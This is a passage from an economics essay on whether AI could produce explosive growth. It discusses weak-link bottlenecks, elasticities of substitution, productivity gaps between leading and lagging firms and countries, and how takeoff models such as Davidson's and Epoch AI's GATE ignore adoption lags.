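These calculations hold the set of automated tasks fixed. Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which machines keep taking over more tasks, including research, and new ideas improve the machines. People get 0.5% better at each task every year. In one version, machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, the gap Jones and Tonetti estimate for American business since 1950. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as in the computer industry.

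At the historical pace, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. At the computer industry's pace, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. The model no longer describes a possible economy once income is infinite, but the result shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it.

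If 5% of tasks always needed people, there would be no explosion in growth. Infinite productivity in the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6, and growth would eventually fall to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people become more productive.

The figures are still changing. In the January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti projected that income would be 19% higher by 2060, rather than 13%. In slides from May, Jones showed growth reaching 13% in the faster scenario, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere" after the rapid improvement in computer chips.

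The weakest input is the estimate of how many tasks firms have automated. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each sector and judge how automated each one was. According to its answers, automation covered 33% of tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. If automation had actually advanced half as fast, their estimate of how much faster machines improve than people would fall from at least 3.6 percentage points a year to at least 0.1.

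The model leaves out organizational delays. Firms switch to a machine as soon as it is cheaper than a worker, without waiting for a manager's attention or a clean parts catalogue. The data still reflect some delay, because the researchers told ChatGPT to allow for the fraction of producers that had automated each task. The historical scenario therefore assumes adoption lags roughly like those of the past, while the faster one assumes that roofers and town councils automate as readily as computer makers.

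### A two-sector illustration

A simpler example separates the effect on the level of output from the effect on its growth. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a fast sector produces F, a slow sector produces S, and total output is

Y = (0.6 F^ρ + 0.4 S^ρ)^(1/ρ)

F and S both start at 1, so Y does too, and S never grows. The slow sector starts with 40% of spending, which matches Cowen's lower estimate for the sluggish part of the economy. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1 / (1 - ρ). The further ρ falls below zero, the harder it is to replace slow output with fast output.

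The table shows what happens if F rises tenfold in ten years.

| ρ | Elasticity | Output after ten years | Average growth per year | Highest output can ever go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| -2.33 | 0.3 | 1.5 times its start | 4% | 1.5 times its start |
| -1 | 0.5 | 2.2 times | 8% | 2.5 times |
| -0.65 | 0.61 | 2.6 times | 10% | 4.1 times |
| Near 0 | Near 1 | 4.0 times | 15% | No ceiling |

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, give -0.65 as the default in GATE, Epoch AI's model of AI and growth. In GATE, this value applies to tasks that workers do, not to sectors.

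With ρ at -0.65, growth in total output slows from 14% in the first year to 6% in the tenth, because the fast sector's products get so cheap that its share of spending drops from 60% to 25%. If F rose tenfold again in each of the next two decades, total output would grow by only 3.4% a year in the second decade and less than 1% a year in the third.

So the slow sector eventually stops growth almost completely, but only after the economy has grown by an average of about 10% a year for a decade. Forecasts need to account for both that decade and the ceiling, because the first few years alone would suggest that the boom will continue.

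The ceiling also limits how long explosive growth could last. At 30% a year, output would reach 2.5 times its starting level in three and a half years and 4.1 times in just over five. With Jones and Tonetti's elasticity of 0.3, it would hit the ceiling in eighteen months. Growth that fast would require a faster boom than the table shows. With ρ at -0.65, F would have to rise tenfold in under four years for total output to average 30% growth.

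### Why the slow sector would not stand still

A real slow sector would change as the rest of the economy grew, in several ways that raise the ceiling.

Workers can move into the slow sector. Suppose 60% of workers start in the fast sector and 40% in the slow one, and slow output (S) is proportional to the number of people producing it. If AI took over all the fast work and everyone moved, S would grow to 2.5 times its starting level, raising the ceiling on total output from 4.1 to about 10 times its starting level. The economy could make this gain only once, and the estimate is generous because a programmer needs years of training to wire a house and a small contractor has a limited number of vans and supervisors.

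Jones and Tonetti's 19% gain also depends heavily on whether workers can change tasks. Their calculation in effect leaves everyone who did cognitive work idle. If those people instead moved to the remaining human tasks, doubling the number of workers there, and were equally good at them, the same formula would give a gain of about 48%. Jones and Tonetti's longer simulations do let workers move.

Buyers can also switch to something else. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo that helps identify the slow work buyers can't avoid. A task is a bottleneck if unlimited growth in output requires unlimited growth in either the amount of the task done or the value of one more unit of it. Wiring buildings is probably a bottleneck, while booking flights through a travel agency turned out not to be. A building permit is essential only because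 the law requires it, so a legislature willing to accept the risks could remove that bottleneck in a day.

By this definition, slow organizations limit the rest of the economy only through products and services that no faster organization supplies. A plumbing wholesaler that still takes orders by fax holds back very little if another wholesaler can deliver the same pipes. The share of American jobs in small firms and local government, 49%, therefore overstates how much of the economy could limit the rest.

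Slow organizations also buy things from fast ones. A pharmacy can sell a better drug without changing how the pharmacy works, and an electrician can install a cheaper battery. Suppose inputs from the fast sector make up 20% of the slow sector's costs, and the slow sector substitutes between inputs with an elasticity of 1. A tenfold rise in F then raises S by 58%. With ρ at -0.65, total output rises to 3.7 times its original level instead of 2.6 times, and there is no longer a ceiling on total output. If the slow sector can't substitute as easily, the gain is smaller and the ceiling remains.

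This route matters because it requires so little AI adoption. The drug company had to learn to use AI, but the pharmacist only had to stock the drug. The route works less well for services such as home care, where customers pay mostly for the staff's time.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine either replaces the worker at a task or doesn't help at all. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests that AI might instead make people better at bottleneck tasks. For example, an apprentice electrician with an AI adviser might do work that now needs a master electrician. This would raise output where it is scarcest, though the contractor would have to adopt the adviser first.

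Coey also expects inventors to concentrate on the bottlenecks, because they would earn the most there, whereas ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve every task according to a fixed pattern. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) similarly finds that capital shifts towards tasks with little data when tasks are hard to substitute for one another. Small organizations often have poor data, so this shift would favor them. But a high price can attract investment only if somebody can charge it. A council whose permits become ten times as valuable to builders doesn't automatically get a bigger budget for processing them.

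If these forces brought half of the slow sector up to the speed of the fast one, the ceiling on total output with ρ at -0.65 would rise from 4.1 to about 12 times the starting level. Most of the disputed differences in elasticity would move the ceiling less than that, so a forecast depends heavily on how much of the slow sector stays slow.

### What GDP counts

Measured growth also depends on which year's prices are used to value output. In the illustration, F rises tenfold while S stays the same. Total output rises 6.4-fold at first-year prices but only 29% at tenth-year prices, because fast products have become very cheap by then. American statisticians update the prices continually, which gives a result close to the 2.6-fold increase in the table.

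These figures are all correct, but they measure different things. A person who mostly wants what the fast sector makes is far better off than the 2.6 implies, while someone who needs a place in a nursing home may hardly benefit. Coey (2025) argues that cost disease could make growth stagnate even as AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. He therefore thinks economists should focus more on how much AI will change productivity in each sector and less on the total.

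That is reasonable advice for judging welfare, but it doesn't answer objections to a forecast of 30% GDP growth, because that forecast is about GDP. It also implies that low measured growth would be weak evidence that AI had changed little.

### How easily one sector's output replaces another's

Most of the evidence for a low elasticity concerns substitution between capital and labor rather than between sectors. Jones and Tonetti cite a review of many studies that puts the capital-labor elasticity at about 0.3, and two recent papers with estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower, because measured substitution between capital and labor includes firms switching some tasks from people to machines.

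They also point out that income earned by computer equipment rose from about 3.7% of American business output to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, even as computing power soared. Buyers evidently didn't increase their use of computers enough to offset the fall in price, which is what an elasticity below 1 would produce.

But elasticities of substitution could be higher between sectors than between tasks. A carmaker can't make up for a missing engine by fitting a windshield, but a family can spend less on restaurants and more on games.

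Economists who study the long shift from farms to factories to services have estimated elasticities of substitution between those three sectors. In *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation* (2013), Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi used American data from after the Second World War. Sorting spending by final product gave an elasticity of about 0.85, while sorting it by the sector that added the value gave one close to zero.

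A restaurant meal illustrates the difference between counting by final product and counting by value added. The first method counts the whole bill as a service, while the second credits part of it to the farmer and part to the factory that made the oven. Diners can eat out less and buy more groceries, but each restaurant meal needs food, an oven and a cook in nearly fixed proportions.

In the two-sector illustration, an elasticity of 0.85 gives growth of 13% to 14% a year for the decade and a ceiling of about 180 times the starting level, which is hardly a limit. With an elasticity of zero, total output can't grow unless the slow sector grows. The value-added figure of zero seems more relevant to what slow organizations themselves contribute, which favors the sceptics. But neither figure measures how well the output of organizations that are quick to use AI can replace the output of slow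 ones, because the service sector includes both software companies and nursing homes.

The past growth of services doesn't prove that the elasticity of substitution is low. *Structural Change with Long-Run Income and Price Effects* (Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, 2021) attributes over three-quarters of the shifts between sectors to rising incomes, because richer people want a different mix of things. If AI makes people richer and they spend the money on care, teaching and restaurant meals, slow services could take a growing share of spending even where substitution is fairly easy.

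The illustration shows roughly what each forecast has to assume. If the fast sector grows tenfold in a decade and the slow one stands still, Cowen's 2.5% growth requires an elasticity of substitution of about 0.2. If the elasticity is higher, his figure also requires AI to speed up the fast sector much less, as he expects. Under the same assumptions about the two sectors, the lower end of Amodei's range, 10%, requires an elasticity of about 0.6. His upper figure of 20% requires either nearly perfect substitution or a fast sector that grows tenfold in little more than five years.

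A low elasticity stops mattering if machines soon do the slow work too. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and others in which growth can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes the same point about Jones's model, whose faster scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040 with an elasticity of only 0.2. The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks robots will match people at general physical work around 2030. After that, he expects limits such as energy to matter more than human labor.

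This prediction is much more aggressive than Jones's and rests largely on recent progress in robot learning and on AI benchmarks for mental work, which may not carry over to physical jobs. It also assumes that employers start using robots soon after the robots are good enough. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep for decades include helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Care homes, small contractors and schools do most of that work, and they would have to buy the robots, trust them and change how their staff work.

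## Whether the gap between fast and slow organizations closes

In 1954 the economist W. Arthur Lewis described a poor country as two economies side by side. A small capitalist part (factories, mines and plantations) used machines and paid wages. A much larger traditional part (family farms, street traders and casual porters) had more people than it needed, so some could leave without reducing its output much. Capitalist employers could therefore hire as many people as they wanted at a wage slightly above what those people had been living on. The employers then invested their profits and hired more.

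In Lewis's account, the gap eventually closes. Once the productive part of the economy has absorbed the surplus workers, employers have to compete for the rest, and pay rises in both parts. This happens only if the productive part needs more workers as it grows. Suppose it starts with 20% of a fixed workforce and its output grows by 10% a year. If output per worker grows by 3% a year, the productive part employs everyone after about 25 years. If AI makes output per worker grow by 10% a year too, the productive part never needs more workers, and the other 80% stay where they are.

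AI could therefore create a lasting dual economy if the firms that use it best grow without hiring. Startups built around AI may be a sign of this, since they have about a quarter fewer employees than similar startups.

People in the slow part of the economy could still become richer. Owners and staff of fast firms would spend some of their income on haircuts, roof repairs and home care. This would raise prices and pay for those services even if the workers did their jobs as before. But this is a weaker effect than the competition for workers that causes Baumol's cost disease. If the fast firms' profits went to a few people who spent little on local services, pay in the slow part might hardly rise.

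### Leading firms pulled away

Productivity gaps between firms were growing long before generative AI. The OECD study *The best versus the rest* (Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, first published in 2016) used company accounts from 24 countries to compare the most productive 5% of firms across all the countries, in each industry and year, with everyone else. Between 2001 and 2013, output per worker in manufacturing grew by 2.8% a year at the leading firms and 0.6% at the others. In services, it grew by 3.6% at the leading firms and 0.4% at the others. At those rates, the leaders' advantage increased by about 30% in manufacturing and 45% in services. Three-quarters of the widening had happened by 2007, so the financial crisis can't be the main cause.

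One objection is that company accounts record money, not quantities, so a firm that raises its prices looks more productive. The researchers tried to correct for this by estimating each firm's markup, the amount by which its price exceeds the cost of producing one more unit. They infer a high markup when a firm pays out an unusually small share of its value added in wages, compared with what labor contributes to output in its industry. A 2019 version of the study, *The Best versus the Rest* by Andrews, Criscuolo and Gal, concludes that rising markups explain less than a third of the divergence in services. Markups don't seem to have driven the divergence in manufacturing at all.

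This correction assumes that labor plays the same part in production at every firm in an industry. That assumption would be a serious problem in a study of AI. A firm that replaced half its staff with software would also have a low wage share, and the correction would wrongly count some of its higher productivity as market power.

Another objection is that Andrews and his colleagues picked the top 5% afresh each year, so their figures don't follow particular firms. If productivity had just become more erratic, each year's leaders would be further ahead without any firm having a lasting lead. But the pattern was similar when they averaged productivity over three years, and membership of the top group became more stable. In services, the share of leaders that had also been leaders two years earlier rose from 33% in 2001–2003 to 43% in 2011–2013.

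The study is less informative about small firms. It includes only firms that averaged more than 20 employees, and its American data come mostly from publicly listed companies, so it wouldn't cover a dental practice or a family roofing firm. In services, the leading firms weren't significantly larger than the rest.

Productivity was weaker overall in the industries where the gap grew most, which suggests that the gap did not widen only because leaders improved faster. A widening about as large as that of 2001 to 2007 was associated with 3.5% lower industry productivity. Firms behind the leaders were also catching up more slowly, with the estimated speed falling by almost 30% between the late 1990s and the end of the period.

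### Catching up without closing the gap

*Last but Not Least* (Berlingieri, Calligaris and colleagues, 2024) examines laggards, defined as the least productive 40% of firms in each country, industry and year. It uses data on firms of all sizes in 13 countries between 1995 and 2014. Laggards employed almost 30% of workers but produced less than 12% of value added. The paper's figures imply that a worker at a firm in the most productive tenth produced about seven times as much as a worker at a laggard. Laggards were small, averaging roughly six to twelve employees, and younger than other firms.

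The further behind a laggard was, the faster it tended to grow. A firm 10% further behind its country's leaders grew about 2.2 percentage points a year faster in less digital industries, but only 1.6 points faster in digital-intensive ones. Catch-up was also slower in industries that employ many highly skilled people.

These speeds probably overstate how much the laggards learned. A firm that loses a big customer can fall into the bottom group one year and recover the next without changing how it works. The data contain a lot of this movement. Productivity typically rose by about 46% in a year at firms in the bottom tenth and fell by about 16% at firms in the top tenth. The growth figures also cover only firms that survived. The comparison between digital and other industries is more reliable because these problems affect both.

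A gap can last even though laggards are always catching up. Suppose leaders improve at a rate g, and each year the others grow by a fraction β of the gap, measured in logarithms. The gap stops changing when the two growth rates are equal, which happens at

gap = g / β

If β is 0.1 and the leaders improve by 2% a year, the gap settles at 0.2, making the leaders 22% more productive than the others. If AI raises the leaders' rate to 10% a year and β stays the same, the gap moves towards 1.0, where the leaders are 2.7 times as productive. Ten years after the change, the leaders would be about twice as productive, and the others would already be growing by 7% a year.

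In this example, slow firms stay far behind the leaders but eventually grow as fast, so a wide and permanent gap doesn't have to hold back total growth for long. A fall in β would hold growth back, as would happen if each new AI system were harder to copy than the one before. By the same formula, the slower catch-up in digital industries implies a log gap about 40% wider there, assuming leaders improve equally fast everywhere. Berlingieri and colleagues did find wider productivity gaps in those industries.

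Their estimates also imply a lower β for older laggards, at about 0.18 for those averaging ten years old and about 0.13 for those averaging fifteen. Many laggards are therefore new firms that haven't yet worked out how to run the business, and a lot of them will leave the bottom group or close. This doesn't look like a dual economy with little movement between its parts. An old family workshop that has been behind for decades is more likely to be stuck.

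### Late arrival and shallow use between countries

Economists have studied the same problem between countries, looking at technologies from the past two centuries. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated that countries adopted 15 technologies an average of 45 years after their invention. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2017) extended the work to 25 technologies, from spinning machines to the internet, in 139 countries.

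Comin and Mestieri used the shape of each country's adoption curve, after allowing for its income, to separate how late a technology arrived from how heavily the country went on to use it. A curve bends most in the years just after a technology arrives, so the bend indicates the arrival date. If the curve stays lower than other countries' curves long afterwards, the country is using the technology less.

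The trends they fitted imply the following for a technology invented in 1820 and for one invented in 1983, the date they use for the internet:

| | Invented in 1820 | Invented in 1983 |
|---|---|---|
| Lag in Western countries | 37 years | 11 years |
| Lag in other countries | 79 years | 14 years |
| Intensity of use in other countries, relative to Western ones | 55% | 24% |

The extra delay before new technologies reached non-Western countries shrank from 42 years to three, while the gap in how much they were used grew from a factor of 1.8 to a factor of four. In Comin and Mestieri's model, these changes account for about 75% of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries since 1820. Less use of technologies after they arrived accounts for the divergence in the twentieth century, although late arrival mattered a good deal in the nineteenth.

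The estimates are rougher than they look in the table. Only 65% of the country-technology pairs gave a plausible and precise adoption lag. Comin and Mestieri also don't try to explain why use diverged, so the results can't show whether the cause was skills, electricity supplies, regulation or something else.

An earlier paper seems to contradict them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, by Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, found that countries' use of a typical technology converged by 4% a year, and three times faster for technologies developed since 1925 than for older ones. Both findings can hold if poor countries gradually narrow the gap on each technology but the gap that remains is larger for newer ones. The same paper found that adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve once depth of use is counted. An S-curve fitted to the share of firms using AI may therefore be a poor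 guide to how much AI they will use.

Some newer evidence suggests that the gap in use has begun to narrow. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo) added six technologies to the data and found convergence for those invented after 1990. But the only technologies in that group are the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and the data count everyone who lives within range of a signal, even if they can't afford a phone that uses it. On this measure, developing countries were 35% ahead of rich ones in 4G, after allowing for income. For personal computers, where the data count machines, average use in developing countries was about half the rich-country level.

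Generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release, according to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. The delay before first use has therefore almost vanished, and countries now differ mainly in depth of use. The report gives reasons to hope that this gap will close too, but they rest largely on the same mobile network data. It also warns of a "dual digital landscape" in which poorer countries make do with simpler technology. In 2023, 12% of Africans had access to 5G, compared with 74% of Europeans.

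### Four ways to close a gap

Slow organizations can copy fast ones. This should work best for a small firm with a good example nearby, and Berlingieri and colleagues cite earlier research which found that laggards follow the best firms in their own country more closely than the best in the world. This puts laggards in poor countries at a disadvantage, because the leading domestic firms may be far behind too. Public bodies can share their methods more freely than businesses can. A council loses nothing by showing its permit system to a neighboring council, though the neighbor has little reason to look at it.

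Tools can also become cheaper. Cloud computing let firms rent computing power instead of buying machines, much as they now rent AI models. DeStefano and others found that it helped firms grow quickly, especially young ones. Yet Berlingieri and colleagues found that lagging firms caught up more slowly in industries that bought more computing services, and the difference in cloud use between large and small firms grew over time. Additional results suggest that these services might speed up catch-up after accounting for other kinds of digital investment. Renting seems to help most when a firm already has the equipment and skills to use what it rents.

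Cheap tools should reach small firms in rich countries first. A public body can afford them but may wait for the next budget. A monthly subscription that costs an American firm an hour of one employee's pay might cost a firm in Kenya a few days' pay.

In a takeover, the buyer brings a system that already runs. A chain that buys a dental practice can install its own scheduling software, so the dentist doesn't have to choose any. American hospitals that belong to groups have the same advantage with predictive AI. But a roofing firm may be worth too little without its owner to attract a buyer. Nobody can buy a county government, though a state can merge it with a neighbor or take over one of its services. In poor countries, a foreign company might buy a bank or a cement plant but not a market stall.

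The last remaining way the gap could close is for slow firms to shut down and better ones to replace them. The OECD study found that this process had weakened. The share of young firms fell, and firms more than ten years old that had lost money for at least two years in a row became more likely to survive. Regulation was part of the reason. The researchers estimate that if governments had opened retail and professional services to competition as quickly as telecommunications, the productivity gap might have grown up to 50% less. Public bodies rarely close, and new firms can't replace them.

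Struggling firms are also more likely to close if their owners can earn more as employees. Lewis's street traders stayed in business because they had no better work available. If AI lets leading firms grow without hiring, owners in rich countries could end up in the same position, and millions of unproductive small firms might survive because their owners accepted very low incomes. The gap would then stay open, since workers couldn't move to more productive firms and weak firms wouldn't close.

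The OECD's *Laggard firms, technology diffusion and its structural and policy determinants*, an earlier version of the laggard study, concludes that governments can help laggards catch up by training workers, easing access to finance and paying directly for research. The study compares countries that also differ in many other ways, so these policies may work less well than the comparison suggests.

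### AI between firms and within them

It is too early to know whether AI has widened the productivity gap between firms. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 mostly shows who uses AI and what they expect from it. Chatterji and colleagues, for example, didn't test whether ChatGPT Enterprise made companies more productive. Large firms use AI more and expect more from it, which points towards a wider gap, as does the startup experiment in which the top firms gained most. But extensive use is about as common among the smallest British firms as among the largest.

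Research on individual workers seems to point the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied about 5,000 customer-support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies. With it, the agents resolved 15% more problems an hour on average. Less experienced and less skilled agents improved in both speed and quality, while the best became only slightly faster and their quality slipped a little. The assistant was trained on past conversations, so its suggestions could pass on the best agents' methods to everyone else.

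AI can narrow the gap between workers within a firm and still widen the gap between firms, because lifting a firm's weaker workers raises its average output. Suppose a strong firm has two workers who produce 10 and 5 units an hour, and a weak firm has two who produce 6 and 3. The strong firm is 1.67 times as productive. Now suppose AI lifts the weaker worker in a firm to 90% of the better one's output. If only the strong firm adopts it, its workers produce 10 and 9, and it becomes 2.1 times as productive as the weak firm. If both adopt it, the ratio returns to 1.67.

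The gap will shrink only if the weak firm gets better methods than its own best worker's. A general AI model might supply them, since it has learned from far more than one firm's records. If it raised both of the weak firm's workers to 9 units, the strong firm would be only 6% ahead. Laggards could then gain the most, because they pay less and find it harder to attract skilled people. The outcome therefore depends on how much good practice is general knowledge rather than particular to each firm. Answering a customer's question about a standard product takes mostly general knowledge, while pricing a roof repair on an old house in a particular town takes more knowledge specific to the firm.

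Running a business is also harder to improve than answering customers' questions. Chatterji and colleagues cite an experiment in which Nicholas Otis and others gave small-business owners in Kenya an AI adviser based on GPT-4. The adviser had no clear effect on average, but owners whose businesses were already doing well earned more, while those whose businesses were doing badly did worse. The struggling owners seem to have asked about harder problems, for which the advice was less useful.

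GPT-4 is old by the standards of late 2026, and a current model might give better advice or do some of the work itself. But the owner of a struggling shop still has to choose the tool, decide what to use it for and check the results alone, while a call center worker has a manager who does those things.

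## How AI takeoff models treat adoption

The leading models of AI takeoff barely account for the difficulty a shop owner might have in choosing an AI tool. Most of them forecast what AI will be able to do, so their dates barely depend on when anyone outside the AI industry uses it. Epoch AI's GATE does forecast economic output, but it assumes that people use AI wherever it is worth using. Slow adoption could therefore make growth forecasts badly wrong while hardly affecting capability forecasts.

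### What the models are trying to date

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time from human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, finds both ends of that interval too vague and prefers to look at physical technology. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year if AI did all their intellectual work. She suspects that many people who aren't worried about AI expect human-level systems soon but think those systems will take a very long time to transform the real world.

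Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think a capability explosion is already happening. But they expect its effects on output to lag, so they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years.

In a 2018 blog post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

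Christiano's definition depends on adoption, because AI can't double output until somebody uses it. Slow adoption could either prevent a takeoff or help make it fast. If slow organizations permanently held growth below 19% a year, there would be no takeoff. If they held it at 5% until AI companies and robot factories could grow without them, output might then double in one year with no four-year doubling before it, which would be a fast takeoff by this definition.

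Christiano's own expectations have become more urgent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano predicted very rapid progress very soon, thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. This forecast is about the power of AI systems and does not show whether he still expects a four-year doubling first.

### Tasks that AI could "readily" automate

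In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy presenting his takeoff model, Tom Davidson considered measuring takeoff by how long economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 30% a year. Growth is easy to measure, but he saw that AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks delayed the effect on GDP or kept it small. A measure based on GDP could then miss the rapid growth in capabilities.

Davidson measured AI progress by the share of cognitive tasks that AI could "readily" automate, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. He defined takeoff as the time this share takes to rise from 20% to 100%. Cognitive tasks include anything a person could do remotely and anything done by the brain, so parts of a plumber's job count. The 20% starting point is somewhat arbitrary. Davidson thought 5% was too low because a single success, such as self-driving cars, might reach it, and 50% was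 too high because AI might already be transforming the world by then. He estimated that automating 20% of cognitive tasks would be worth roughly $10 trillion a year.

AI can readily automate a task, in his sense, if three things are true:

1. It would be profitable for organizations to do the engineering and change their work so that AI could perform the task.
2. They could finish those changes within a year if they made them one of their priorities.
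3. There is enough computing power to run AI in place of everyone who does the task.

The second condition excludes most of what makes low-capacity organizations slow. A dental practice with nobody free for a week could probably install an AI scheduling system within a year if it made that a priority, so the task counts as automated even if the practice never installs one. A small firm may still fail the first condition, because it may never recover the fixed cost of setting up an AI system, however hard it tries.

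Davidson's calculation has two steps. He first estimates how much more "effective compute" AI developers need for 100% of tasks than for 20%. Effective compute is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, and his best guess is 10,000 times as much, with anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then simulates how quickly the largest training runs would grow by that factor. The answer depends heavily on how much AI helps:

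| Version of the calculation | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Simple calculation, with no help from AI | 8 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, before AI automates anything | 12 |
| Full model with best-guess inputs, with AI automation | 5 |
| Median of many runs with uncertain inputs | 3 |

Davidson describes the simple calculation as roughly what would happen if nobody ever deployed the AI systems except for demonstrations. With best-guess inputs, automation brings full capability seven years earlier in his full model, so even a complete refusal to use AI would delay it by only about seven years in the model.

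Slow adoption by town councils and roofers would cause a much smaller delay. In Davidson's model, takeoff speeds up partly because AI automates software and chip research, which AI and chip companies do themselves. The rest of the economy contributes through higher GDP, which allows more spending on training. AI companies can also spend more by taking a larger share of existing investment.

Davidson lists the lag between developing and deploying AI among the things the model ignores. He informally adjusted his personal estimates for this lag and for the chance of more abrupt advances than the model can represent. His median stayed at about three years, but his range widened to between 0.3 and 20 years, compared with 0.8 to 12.5 years for the middle 80% of the model's runs. Even these adjusted figures describe what AI could readily automate, so they don't forecast when organizations will have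 automated it.

### An economy with two lags

A small calculation shows how far apart the two dates could be. Suppose AI suddenly becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks at year 0, and its share then rises steadily to 100% at year 3, in line with Davidson's median. Half of the economy, measured by the value of its tasks, adopts each advance one year after it becomes possible. The other half takes eight years.

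| Year | Tasks AI could do | Automated in the fast half | Automated in the slow half | Automated in the whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 47% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| 1.75 | 67% | 40% | 0% | 20% |
| 3 | 100% | 73% | 0% | 37% |
| 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | 20% | 60% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Realized automation, the share of tasks that AI actually does, passes 20% at year 1.75 and reaches 50% at year 4. It stays there until year 8, when the slow half begins adopting, and reaches 100% at year 11. The rise from 20% to 100% takes nine and a quarter years, while capability makes the same rise in three.

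The takeoff is slow in the example because some organizations are seven years behind others, not because the average lag is long. If every organization took eight years, realized automation would go from 20% at year 8 to 100% at year 11, just as fast as capability but later. A forecaster therefore needs to know how widely adoption lags vary, not just the lag for a typical firm.

Observers could also mistake the stall for a lasting dual economy. By year 6 in this example, automation would have been stuck at 50% for two years, and half of the economy would have automated nothing. But that half would start automating two years later.

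This example assumes a fixed eight-year lag, but Patel and Aschenbrenner expect adoption to get much easier once AI can do a whole job. Suppose the slow half ignores the weaker systems and adopts the complete one a year after it appears. Realized automation still passes 20% at year 1.75 and reaches 50% at year 4, but then it jumps to 100%. The rise from 20% to 100% now takes two and a quarter years, while capability took three. Slow early adoption can therefore make the economic takeoff more sudden than the rise in AI capability.

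Real organizations wouldn't fall into two distinct groups, so the stall and the jump would both be smoother. Also, 50% automation doesn't mean half of the possible gain in output, since the slow half may make things that the fast half can't replace.

### GATE, where AI is used as soon as it pays

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) presents the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, which works as a loop. Investment buys computing power and better algorithms. These let AI take over more tasks and do them more cheaply, which raises output. Part of the extra output then goes back into AI investment.

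A single imaginary planner makes all the decisions, choosing how much the world saves and invests to maximize the value of everyone's consumption over time. Economists often use such a planner to avoid modeling markets, but here it also leaves out the people who cause adoption lags, such as managers who have to give approval and wholesalers who have to clean up their parts catalogues.

GATE includes costs for expanding computing equipment and other physical capital too fast, such as by rushing to build chip factories, but in the model a hospital can reorganize instantly. Potlogea and Ho use "full automation" to mean that AI can do every task, whether or not it is actually doing them all.

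With its default settings, GATE predicts that world output will grow by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho call extremely unlikely. In the model, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated between 50% and 70% of them. Epoch AI warns users that these results are conditional and are not its own forecasts.

Users can switch on three optional frictions to tame the model:

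- AI developers capture only part of the value of their research, so they invest less in it.
- Investors don't know how much AI will be able to automate. In the version Potlogea and Ho tested, there is a 50% chance that it will never get past 30% of tasks.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over never move to other tasks.

With all three frictions included, output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still becomes explosive near full automation. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on perfect investment or on workers who change jobs easily. It isn't evidence about adoption, because none of the three frictions adds a delay between a task becoming automatable and a firm automating it.

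Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that sceptics have criticized GATE for omitting diffusion and the robots needed for manual work. They reply that other critics find the model too conservative, and that adding more and more bottlenecks could amount to forcing it towards a result chosen in advance. That worry is fair for bottlenecks with little evidence behind them, but a diffusion lag is one of the easier additions to justify, because every earlier technology with good records took years to spread.

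A lag in adoption might also help explain the puzzling gap between AI investment in GATE and in reality. GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of world output, compared with the $500 billion promised for OpenAI's Stargate data centers. Real investors may expect customers to adopt AI slowly. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a dollar that arrives eight years late is worth 47 cents today. Halving the present value of expected returns would reduce investment, though probably not by enough to explain such a large gap.

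The biggest obstacle to using GATE for this question is that AI can't improve enormously within a year in the model unless the economy also grows enormously. Potlogea and Ho say that a "software intelligence explosion," in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves without more hardware, would require the whole economy to grow by something like 1,000% a year, so they treat it as impossible in GATE. The model therefore can't represent a world in which AI advances rapidly while most organizations carry on as before, which many forecasters now expect.

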